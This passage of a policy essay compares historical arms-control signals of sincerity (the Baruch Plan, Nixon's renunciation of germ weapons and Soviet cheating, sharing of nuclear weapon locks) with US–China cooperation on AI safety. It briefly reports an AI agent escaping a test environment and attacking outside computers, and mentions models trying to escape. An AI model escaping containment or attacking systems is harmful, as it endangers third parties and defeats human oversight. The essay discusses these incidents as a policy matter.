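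Zaidi and Dafoe say the order of stages in the American plan contained a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would give up very little in the early stages, so it could quit while keeping its bombs and a map of Soviet uranium. Wallace made the same complaint to Truman in July, writing that the Soviet Union held only two bargaining cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Amodei's plan to slow AI raises a similar difficulty, since the United States would keep its lead while it negotiated.

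Gromyko's sequence would have been worse for Washington. The United States would have destroyed the weapon that it thought offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and would then have had only Stalin's word that he was not building one. Moscow would have had to trust the Americans too, since they could have hidden a few bombs or secretly made more. But the risks were not the same, because the United States already had plants and the Soviet Union was still trying to build them. It is hard to think of a sequence that would have seemed fair to both, since only the United States had bombs to destroy at the start.

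### The vote of December 1946

Gromyko's position softened in the autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, traces the change through cables from Stalin's files. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose all verification. On November 7, after American criticism on this point, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later.

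The concession didn't save the talks. On December 30 the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". A Soviet diplomat could instead have concluded that his country would lose every important vote without a veto.

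In June 1947 the Soviet delegation finally gave details of the inspection it would accept. An international commission would visit mines and plants periodically, and could make special inspections if it suspected a violation. But it could only recommend punishment to the Security Council, where the veto applied. The United States rejected this proposal as well.

### What the two governments thought in private

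Many influential Americans had little faith in international control of atomic energy. A 1946 Joint Chiefs of Staff paper, published by the U.S. State Department, found that no realistic system of inspection was yet in sight. Admiral William Leahy, the president's military chief of staff, advised Baruch to accept no limit on bomb production until inspection worked and the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies. His letter, in the same State Department collection, shows that he expected the bomb to be useful in negotiating those treaties, so his second condition was about diplomatic advantage, while the first was about atomic danger.

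General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. One of his reasons was a secret effort by the United States and its partners to buy up the world's uranium. Groves claimed in December 1945 that they controlled 97% of its output. The American delegation was thus proposing a worldwide survey of uranium while its own government hid an attempt to corner the market. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and almost no one knew how few it had. One American war plan of January 1946 assumed a supply of 196, but at the end of that year the country had about seven.

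According to Zaidi and Dafoe, most historians conclude that Baruch and his team preferred no deal to one that required real compromise. Truman seems to have been interested at first, but by mid-1946 he had decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. His administration kept negotiating mostly for propaganda, so that Moscow would take the blame when the talks failed.

Soviet leaders were no more committed to an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway thinks Stalin and Molotov watched the talks closely to deny the Americans any political benefit from their atomic monopoly. He sees no evidence in the cables that they wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

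Stalin had spies in the American and British atomic projects. Documents from the Wilson Center describe how Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, wrote requests for the technical information he needed and assessed what Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, supplied. The American offer to reveal secrets stage by stage was therefore worth less to Moscow than Washington supposed. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spying turned many Americans against sharing anything, although historians disagree about how far it changed policy.

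In July, while the commission was meeting, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll to see what they would do to warships. Zaidi and Dafoe connect the tests with rivalry between the American armed services, each of which wanted a bigger part in atomic war. People abroad had no reason to think of that rivalry. In a letter of July 23, posted by UC San Diego, Wallace told Truman that the tests, the continued production of bombs and the search for distant air bases must make Americans seem to be "only paying lip service to peace at the conference table". The tests probably did not change Stalin's mind, since he had already decided to build a bomb, but they gave anyone who doubted Baruch's speech a good reason to keep doubting it.

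### Was the offer sincere, and would a better one have worked?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control. By contrast, Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed it as an "obvious propaganda ploy".

The Americans involved had different motives. Oppenheimer and his colleagues seem to have believed that their plan could work and was the best available. Baruch supported a version that he thought safe for the United States, and gave up quickly when Moscow objected. Other officials valued the talks mainly as a way to embarrass the Soviet Union. A government can make a proposal with all these motives at once, so there may be no single answer when a rival asks whether "the Americans" are sincere.

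Some historians think the United States missed an opportunity. James Chace's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1996) argued that if Washington had followed the approach favoured by Stimson and Acheson, the two powers "might well have reached an agreement". Stimson had wanted to make Moscow a direct offer to share peaceful atomic technology if it did not build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find Stimson's idea poorly thought out, because he said nothing about safeguards or about what would happen if someone cheated.

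Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet plants. The Soviets had reason to fear this, since some American generals were calling for a preventive attack. Stalin also didn't want foreign inspectors, and the two countries were already quarrelling over Europe, Turkey and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal would have been possible only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had been militarily equal. They admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

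The evidence favours them over Chace. Stalin's concession on inspection in November is the best evidence for Chace's view, but it came after public criticism and did not slow the bomb programme. Still, a better offer would have been worth making. Even a Soviet leader willing to live without the bomb might have refused Baruch's terms, so Washington learned little about Stalin from the refusal. If he had turned down an offer in which the Americans gave up something early, Washington and the other countries on the commission would have learned more.

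### The four questions

On paper, the Baruch Plan would have restricted the country proposing it, the United States, more than any of the AI measures described so far. The United States would have given up its atomic weapons and the right to make them, and placed its atomic plants under an international body. But the restrictions would have applied to other countries first, and the United States could have withdrawn before they applied to it.

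The sacrifice the Baruch Plan offered was also weak evidence of sincerity. Giving up the only atomic bombs in the world would have been an enormous sacrifice, and hardly any government would have made it insincerely. Offering to give them up was much easier, especially for officials who expected a refusal. Washington could have added a smaller, immediate sacrifice. It could have stopped bomb production during the talks, though Moscow had no reliable way to confirm that. It could also have cancelled the Bikini tests, which everyone would have noticed.

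The plan's great strength was verification, and Gromyko's first draft had nothing comparable. The Authority's staff would have managed the dangerous plants themselves and would have learned far more than they could from occasional visits. The consultants suggested that the Authority might start keeping accounts of production in American plants early on, but Baruch stressed the uranium survey. A Soviet official could not have confirmed until the final stage that the American bombs were gone.

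Unlike the chip controls, the plan did contain a condition on which the United States would give up its advantage, but the condition was vague. Baruch did not say who would decide that controls were "adequate", and he made American compliance subject to the country's constitutional processes, which gave the Senate a chance to refuse. It might have helped to use the consultants' idea that the Authority would certify that it controlled raw materials before moving on to other work. The treaty could have required the United States to stop making bombs on the day of that certification. The Soviet Union would then have received something in return for its first concession, and the Americans would still have had their seven or so bombs while they waited for the second.

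## The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

In the atomic talks of 1946, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up anything first. In November 1969, however, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return, and the Army destroyed its stocks over the next three years. The Soviet Union joined a treaty against such weapons in 1972, but it had already decided to expand its own secret programme into the largest in history.

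### Nixon's decision

The Army had worked on biological weapons for 25 years. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, its stockpile included anthrax and tularemia bacteria for killing people, three other microbes for making them ill, and two toxins. The Army kept bomblets and spray tanks filled with these agents in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

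The documents in Wampler (2001), *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, show that concern about public opinion prompted the review. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a study because he expected growing criticism of chemical and biological weapons, which the Vietnam War had made more controversial. Nixon's science advisers recommended giving up biological weapons altogether. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued in papers he sent to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser and his former colleague, that the weapons were dangerous to keep and had little military use. Laird wanted to keep only defensive research, and State Department staff advised the secretary of state to support him.

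Nixon announced the decision on November 25. The secret order behind it, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), published by the State Department, renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and limited future work to defence. But it allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of germs needed to plan defences. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation.

The order did not settle what to do about toxins, which are poisons made by living things and could count as either chemical or biological weapons. The stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought only the incapacitating toxin deserved more research. In February 1970, Nixon also renounced toxin weapons.

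By the end of 1972 the Army had destroyed its stocks, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax, while American and foreign reporters watched. The CIA disobeyed and kept a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, as a Senate investigation found in 1975.

Nixon also renounced the weapons to gain political credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that former president Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved the renunciation. The Army still destroyed the weapons, despite this political motive.

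### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons.

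The convention provides for no inspectors. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft included on-site verification and that the two superpowers removed it. But Jonathan Tucker, a historian of these weapons, says in a study with Erin Mahan that the draft had no such provision. Under the final text, a country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

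The treaty also allows work on dangerous germs for protective or peaceful purposes, so the purpose of the work can determine whether a laboratory is breaking the treaty. A scientist could grow a drug-resistant strain of plague to test a vaccine or to fill a bomb. For this reason, the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had rejected a similar arrangement for atomic energy. Outsiders face the same difficulty when an AI company tests whether its model can help design a pathogen.

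### Why Moscow expanded its programme

The Soviet programme began in 1928, so American conduct in 1969 did not provoke it. Leitenberg reports that the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. On either account, Soviet leaders decided to expand the programme before they signed the convention. It grew to 40 or 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation.

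The Soviet records of this decision are still secret. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed scientists from the programme for their 2012 history, but none had clearance to know how leaders reached the decision. Any account of the motives is therefore partly inference.

Zilinskas gives most weight to two men. One, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, wanted money for genetic engineering. Soviet science had fallen far behind in that field because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that the surest way to get the money was to promise weapons. He is quoted as saying that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas is not certain that the quotation is genuine.

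General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing Soviet programme, had to defend it against other officers. One of its scientists later recalled that it had achieved so little by the late 1960s that commanders considered closing it. Some thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, and Zilinskas suggests that the American renunciation may have strengthened their case, since the Americans had found germ weapons of little military use. Smirnov's best reply would have been that the Americans were lying. Zilinskas thinks he probably said so, and that Soviet military intelligence, which routinely exaggerated American threats, would have supported him.

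If that is right, Smirnov used the charge of American deceit to win an argument in Moscow, whether or not he believed it. Biological weapons had other attractions for the Soviet Union. The General Staff feared a nuclear war that would leave the country worse off than the United States, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969. Secret weapons might have offered an advantage in a war with either country, and a treaty without inspectors made them easier to hide.

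### Did Soviet officials think the renunciation was a trick?

In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by Boris Petrovsky, the minister of health, visited former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained of the visit's "superficiality". Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, wondered whether the visitors suspected that weapons research was continuing. Wade was guessing, and the officials had reason to look unimpressed because their own government was hiding a weapons programme. In any case, the visit came too late to explain the expansion.

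The scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed all remembered being told at KGB briefings that the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude. These recollections are good evidence of what the programme's staff heard, but not of what Soviet leaders believed. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence agencies must have known the truth, though they may not have passed it on.

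According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence never found an offensive American programme after 1971. But the Soviets claimed that the Americans had moved the work into universities and companies, so believers could explain every failed search by saying that the work was well hidden.

Other evidence suggests that some of the disbelief was sincere. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012) argues that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating because they would have cheated themselves. To show how such reasoning could work, Zilinskas cites a 1970 article in an American army journal on "ethnic weapons" that would harm only some races. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and a Soviet officer could easily have assumed the same of an American one.

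Wampler suggests that revelations about the CIA's biological work helped motivate the Soviet programme. The illegal stock can't explain the decision to expand, because the Senate investigation exposed the stock about four years after that decision. The exposure could have helped sustain the suspicion.

### The false messages

The American government had also given Moscow a more direct reason to doubt the renunciation. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they had a double agent report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, described the deception in *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000). Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the messages only in early 1971, and that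 the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had urged the White House to publicise any renunciation widely to overcome what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". For more than a year, while the White House publicly said the programme was over, other American officials secretly told Moscow that it was continuing.

Historians have good evidence that this operation took place, but its effect is uncertain. It could have had some influence, since the messages stopped only months before the Central Committee approved the expansion. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" in 2012 and thought it may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. By 2014, after interviewing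 former officials and scientists, Leitenberg had concluded that the operation had not affected the decision to violate the convention.

Leitenberg also notes that the Central Committee documents he obtained never mention the operation. This is weak evidence that it mattered little, because the documents date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Stronger evidence is that Moscow was already moving in the same direction. Garthoff found an index entry for a secret decree of August 1967 that, by his account, ordered Soviet preparations to match the American programme. Most likely, the Soviet Union would have expanded its programme anyway, and the false messages made it harder for anyone in Moscow to object.

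The operation still shows how a government can undermine its own signal of sincerity. In the first section's worked example, a government's sacrifice raised a rival's estimate of its sincerity from 30% to 72%. Suppose a trusted spy then tells the rival that the sacrifice was a trick. The rival thinks it would receive such a report in 80% of cases where the sacrifice was a trick and in 10% of cases where it was not. Of 1,000 cases, 720 are sincere and 280 are not, so the report would arrive in 72 sincere cases and 224 insincere ones. The estimate falls to 24%, below the original 30%. These figures are invented too, but they show why a rival may believe one secret report over much public evidence.

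### From Sverdlovsk to the trilateral visits

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the American government asked about the outbreak, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The convention gave the Americans no right to inspect the site. Meselson, who had advised Kissinger ten years earlier, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed he led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

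The West learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain. In 1990 and 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and his foreign minister about the biological weapons programme on as many as fifteen occasions. Leitenberg says Soviet documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes documents that show Soviet leaders debating how to cover it up. Gorbachev, Kydd's example of a reassuring leader, made real sacrifices in other kinds of arms control, but Western governments would have been wrong to conclude from them that he was honest about biological weapons.

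Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running an offensive programme until he toured American sites with a Soviet team in December 1991. He defected the next year, so he had some reason to flatter his new hosts, but his account suggests that even senior people had believed the KGB's story.

In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed and promised to end it. When new defectors said that the work was continuing, the United States and Britain pressed Russia to agree to the Trilateral Statement of September 1992. It allowed visits to civilian biological sites in all three countries, with visits to military sites to follow. American and British experts went to several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian experts visited sites in Britain and the United States, including a plant in Indiana that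 the US Army had built during the Second World War to make germ weapons and Pfizer later used to make antibiotics.

The visits never reached the Russian defence ministry's three main laboratories. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for stalling until the talks ended in 1996. American and European aid programmes did better at the civilian sites, where they paid to convert former weapons facilities to peaceful work. Western officials could then see what the scientists there were doing, and the money gave the laboratories their own reason to admit foreigners. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again denied that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive programme.

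The members of the Biological Weapons Convention had been negotiating a protocol to add monitoring. In July 2001 the administration of President George W. Bush rejected the draft. It doubted that the protocol would catch violators and feared that inspections would expose American defensive research and companies' secrets. The doubt was reasonable, because the Soviet Union had hidden much of its programme in institutes that looked civilian. But the rejection also denied other states a way to check American conduct.

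Less than two months later, reporters at *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and built a small plant that could have made germs. American officials said the projects were defensive research, which the convention allows and Nixon's 1969 order had expressly protected. Russian officials could cite the projects when they accused the United States of cheating, though the projects do not show that Nixon's renunciation was false.

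### The four questions

The renunciation at first bound only the United States. Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union or ask it to do the same. A later president could have reversed the decision until the Biological Weapons Convention made it a legal duty. The order also allowed research that a suspicious foreign observer could mistake for weapons work.

The size of the sacrifice is harder to judge. The United States gave up an arsenal it had already built, which a government that only wanted to stay ahead would hesitate to do. But Nixon's advisers thought the arsenal had little military value, and the country still had nuclear and chemical weapons. A Soviet general who agreed with them would have thought the sacrifice small, while one who believed germ weapons could decide a war would have doubted that the Americans had given them up.

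Moscow could more easily check that the known weapons had been destroyed than that no others existed. Reporters saw the Army destroy its stocks, and Soviet officials visited some of the buildings, but a single visit could not rule out secret work at a university or a company. Washington could have invited Soviet scientists to come back regularly and choose which former weapons sites to see. That would have given honest officials in Moscow evidence to counter the KGB's briefings, though it might not have changed the decision. Openness may also have helped the Soviet weapons program. The Army published technical details of its old germ weapons, and the Soviet Union appears to have copied a bomblet from American documents.

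Nixon placed no restriction on the Soviet Union, so he had none to ease in return for good behaviour. Moscow also lost nothing by refusing to follow his example, or by breaking the convention while its programme stayed secret. Washington could have kept its own renunciation unconditional and still tied a separate benefit to inspection, such as joint medical research with Soviet institutes that admitted foreign scientists. This might have given Ovchinnikov, who wanted modern biology, an alternative to the money the generals were offering.

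## Sharing safety technology with a rival

A government can try to reassure a rival by helping it control its own dangerous technology. Such help is hard to explain as an attempt to weaken the rival, and it may make both sides safer even if the rival still doubts the helper's motives. By contrast, when Nixon gave up biological weapons, Soviet officials could suspect that the Americans had secretly kept some. The United States shared locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, but similar efforts with China and Pakistan stalled.

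### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that should stop anyone without the code from setting it off, including thieves, terrorists and officers acting without orders. The United States wanted such locks because it kept many weapons at its allies' bases. At one German airfield, inspectors found a German pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons, guarded by a lone 18-year-old American sentry. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, but Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

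In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for all American nuclear weapons in Europe. The earliest were three-digit combination locks. Some of them only blocked a space where the crew had to insert a part before firing. A thief could have wired around a lock like that, so engineers put later versions deep inside the warhead. The most advanced ones take a twelve-digit code and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

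Explaining a combination lock reveals little about the bomb, but a modern permissive action link (PAL) is much harder to explain without also explaining how the warhead fires.

### Who got help

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that it could do so because both countries would clearly benefit from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Soviet officials had little reason to suspect a trick, because they could build the locks themselves and choose their own codes.

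China asked for the same help with PALs about twenty years later. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, gives the American side of the story in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. In the early 1980s Agnew, by then a private citizen, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site, and he passed the Chinese request on to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

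By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China kept its warheads safe mainly by handling them carefully. The warheads apparently lacked a feature that prevents a nuclear blast if the ordinary explosives go off by accident. Hecker hoped to work on such problems with Chinese weapons scientists, but the State Department limited the joint programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, and the programme collapsed. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation there.

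American officials had some reason to be wary. When Hecker visited China in October 1994, Chinese scientists said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. China carried out a test that same week without telling the visitors. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, in a later history that Hecker cites, wrote that the test was meant to develop more advanced warheads. China did test a safer explosive in July 1996, so safety was also a real reason for its testing.

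The United States and Pakistan were suspicious of each other. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a *New York Times* report that Washington debated sharing nuclear security techniques after Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of September 2001. Atomic scientists were in favour, but other officials said the law prohibited it. Some also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons, a concern that had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing with China its permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. The Pakistanis suspected that American locks might contain a secret "kill switch", as a recipient may when it cannot see how the technology works.

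### What separated success from failure

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases of American cooperation with rivals on nuclear safety. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ding found that complexity and trust were the main factors. A government can describe a simple safety device to a rival it distrusts, but sharing a complex one takes far more trust because engineers from both countries have to work together closely, and each side risks exposing its secrets.

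RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly argues that earlier contact between experts helped the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate, and that a lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Hecker's account complicates the claim about China, because American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists had been visiting each other for more than a decade by 1994. They got on well and wanted to do more, but they lacked the confidence of officials in Washington, who worried about spying and about China's links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

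The law seems to have mattered less than officials claimed. The Nonproliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, so it could not have stopped the first sharing with Moscow. In the early 1970s, Washington got around the treaty to help France with PALs. French scientists described their work, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track.

American and Chinese AI researchers already know each other fairly well. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the leading foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers since 2017. But as with the nuclear scientists, contact between researchers does not mean their governments trust each other.

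### Why AI safety methods are often dual-use

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and military uses, or more loosely, both safe and dangerous ones. A permissive action link (PAL) makes a nuclear bomb harder to misuse without making the explosion any larger. Many AI safety methods also make models more useful, so sharing them with a rival is less straightforward.

One safety technology with other uses is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that earn higher ratings. Developers can use this to teach a model to refuse to help with a bioweapon, but RAND points out that they can just as well use it to teach the model Communist Party ideology. The same training can serve a censor who needs a model that reliably refuses forbidden topics, or an army that needs one that reliably follows orders.

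Tests can also be dual-use. A developer that has a good test of whether a model can break into computers can use it to train the model to do so. Research into how models work internally can be dual-use too. RAND notes that it has sometimes inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who cannot buy enough chips. An American laboratory that published such a design in the name of safety could weaken the chip controls.

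Some safety research is riskier to share than other safety research. A method for training models to obey, for example, would help a rival more than an agreed definition of a serious accident would.

### What rivals could share most safely

Bucknall and colleagues ask four things about any proposed cooperation:

1. Would it advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere?
2. Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
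3. Would it expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid?
4. Would it give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software?

They apply these criteria to four kinds of technical work. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for research. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safely they behave.

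| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

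Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the most suitable areas, though they do not rule out the others. Their ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, and each one covers a wide field. Evaluations, for example, include both testing whether a model makes false statements and testing whether it can help to build a weapon, which is much more sensitive. The ratings also cover only the risks. Protocols are rated as low-risk partly because they mostly contain what everyone already knows, and agreeing to them may not make a rival much safer.

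### Two examples

Suppose the United States and China want a common standard for reporting AI incidents. The standard would define what counts as an incident, for example an AI agent getting out of a test and attacking outside computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. It would also set out what a company must report, such as what the agent did, what harm followed and how people stopped it.

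An incident-reporting standard like this would not make anyone's models more capable, give either country a technical lead, or require access to a rival's models. RAND notes that all three Chinese AI regulations in force when it wrote required some kind of incident reporting, so the United States might learn more from China than China would learn from it. The standard could have companies leave out the software flaws that an agent had exploited, to protect the most sensitive details.

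The remaining risk is political. Bucknall and colleagues warn that countries often try to shape international standards to suit themselves. Beijing might want a chatbot's forbidden political remarks to count as an incident, while American companies might want to exclude anything that happened inside their own laboratories. To deal with this, negotiators could start with a short list of incidents that both sides fear. The standard is therefore suitable for sharing, even if the governments' official talks don't lead to a channel for exchanging the reports themselves.

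Suppose an American laboratory offers a Chinese one its full test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The test includes the questions, the experts' answers and the best techniques for getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers need these techniques because a model that seems harmless when they ask it simple questions may prove much more capable with the right instructions and tools.

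A rival could use those newer techniques to improve its own models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and later became part of how some models normally work. A rival could also treat the test score as a target and train a model to raise it. The answers would contain specialist knowledge about pathogens, and running the test jointly could give each laboratory privileged access to the other's models. The effect on AI progress worldwide would probably be small, but the package does badly enough on the other criteria that the laboratory should not share it.

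The two laboratories could still exchange general methods for making tests reliable, such as ways to tell whether a model saw the questions during training. Each could then run its own tests and tell the other only whether a model had crossed an agreed danger line. Shanghai AI Lab has already built its own tests for extreme risks, which may make this easier. Early experiments with secure computing suggest that an outside examiner could test a model without revealing the questions to its developer.

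### Would a safer rival move faster?

RAND's main objection to technical sharing is that "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations drive faster. An army that trusts its AI more may put it into more weapons, even if the AI is still too unreliable for them. American officials similarly feared that Pakistan might keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks. The history of such locks, known as PALs, in the United States gives the objection some support. American commanders resisted them at first, but came to accept them partly because the locks let them spread nuclear weapons more widely in a crisis without losing control of them.

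Some invented figures show when the objection would be right. Suppose a rival runs 100 powerful AI systems, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, for an average of one accident a year. A shared safety method then cuts each system's chance to 0.4%. If the rival still runs 100 systems, the average falls to 0.4 accidents a year. If it feels safe enough to run 250, the average returns to one, and with 400 it rises to 1.6.

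Whether sharing safety technology would speed up a rival depends on whether fear of accidents is holding the rival back. Many Americans who oppose sharing also believe that China will race ahead whatever the danger. If they are right, sharing would not speed China up much and would mostly prevent accidents. The objection to sharing is stronger for military uses, since a commander has good reason to reject a weapon that might attack his own troops and would use it more if it became dependable. The objection is weaker for a method that only helps a laboratory notice when a model is trying to escape.

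Supporters of sharing also argue that China's researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND partly accepts this but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress became much faster. Amodei says progress has sped up, which strengthens RAND's reply. Faster progress also makes preventing accidents more urgent, because a Chinese laboratory that needs a year to rediscover a safety method may build several generations of models without it in the meantime.

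*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by scientists from several countries, compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about safety. The comparison works well for accidents that would hurt everyone, but less well for methods with military value, because a rival state could use those methods against the state that shared them, a risk Boeing doesn't face when it shares safety information with Airbus.

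### The four questions

Sharing a safety method does not oblige a country to use it. Kennedy's order required the United States to put locks on its own nuclear weapons, at least those in Europe, and an American offer to share the locks would have been less convincing if American bombs had none. Likewise, a country's offer to share AI safety standards is less convincing if it does not follow them itself.

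A government usually gives up little by sharing safety technology, because governments prefer to share what reveals least. Even so, sharing can be good evidence that a government believes its own warning. A government that used the danger only as an excuse to hold its rival back would not want to help make the rival's AI safer, since every accident the rival had would strengthen the case for more restrictions. Sharing does not prove goodwill, because a hostile government that feared an accident would also want to help.

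The recipient can check a safety method if it can examine the whole method. Open software would avoid much of the suspicion Pakistan had about American locks, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest paying outsiders to find hidden flaws in jointly built tools. Publishing a method also takes it outside American export rules, but makes it available to everyone. The country that shares a method has a harder time checking whether the recipient uses it. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said the US Air Force set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has said it never used such a code to enable a missile.

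The early PAL designs were not tied to any restriction that Washington could ease. With AI, sharing could make a safety condition on chip licences more practical, because Washington could give Chinese developers the less sensitive methods they would need to meet it. Beijing would have more reason to believe that Washington wanted Chinese developers to succeed.

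## The US–China government talks and the AI incident channel

A shared definition of a serious AI accident won't help much in an emergency if neither government knows whom to call. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, more than two years after their officials first met to discuss AI. By early December neither government had said publicly who would answer the other's warnings.

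### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting.

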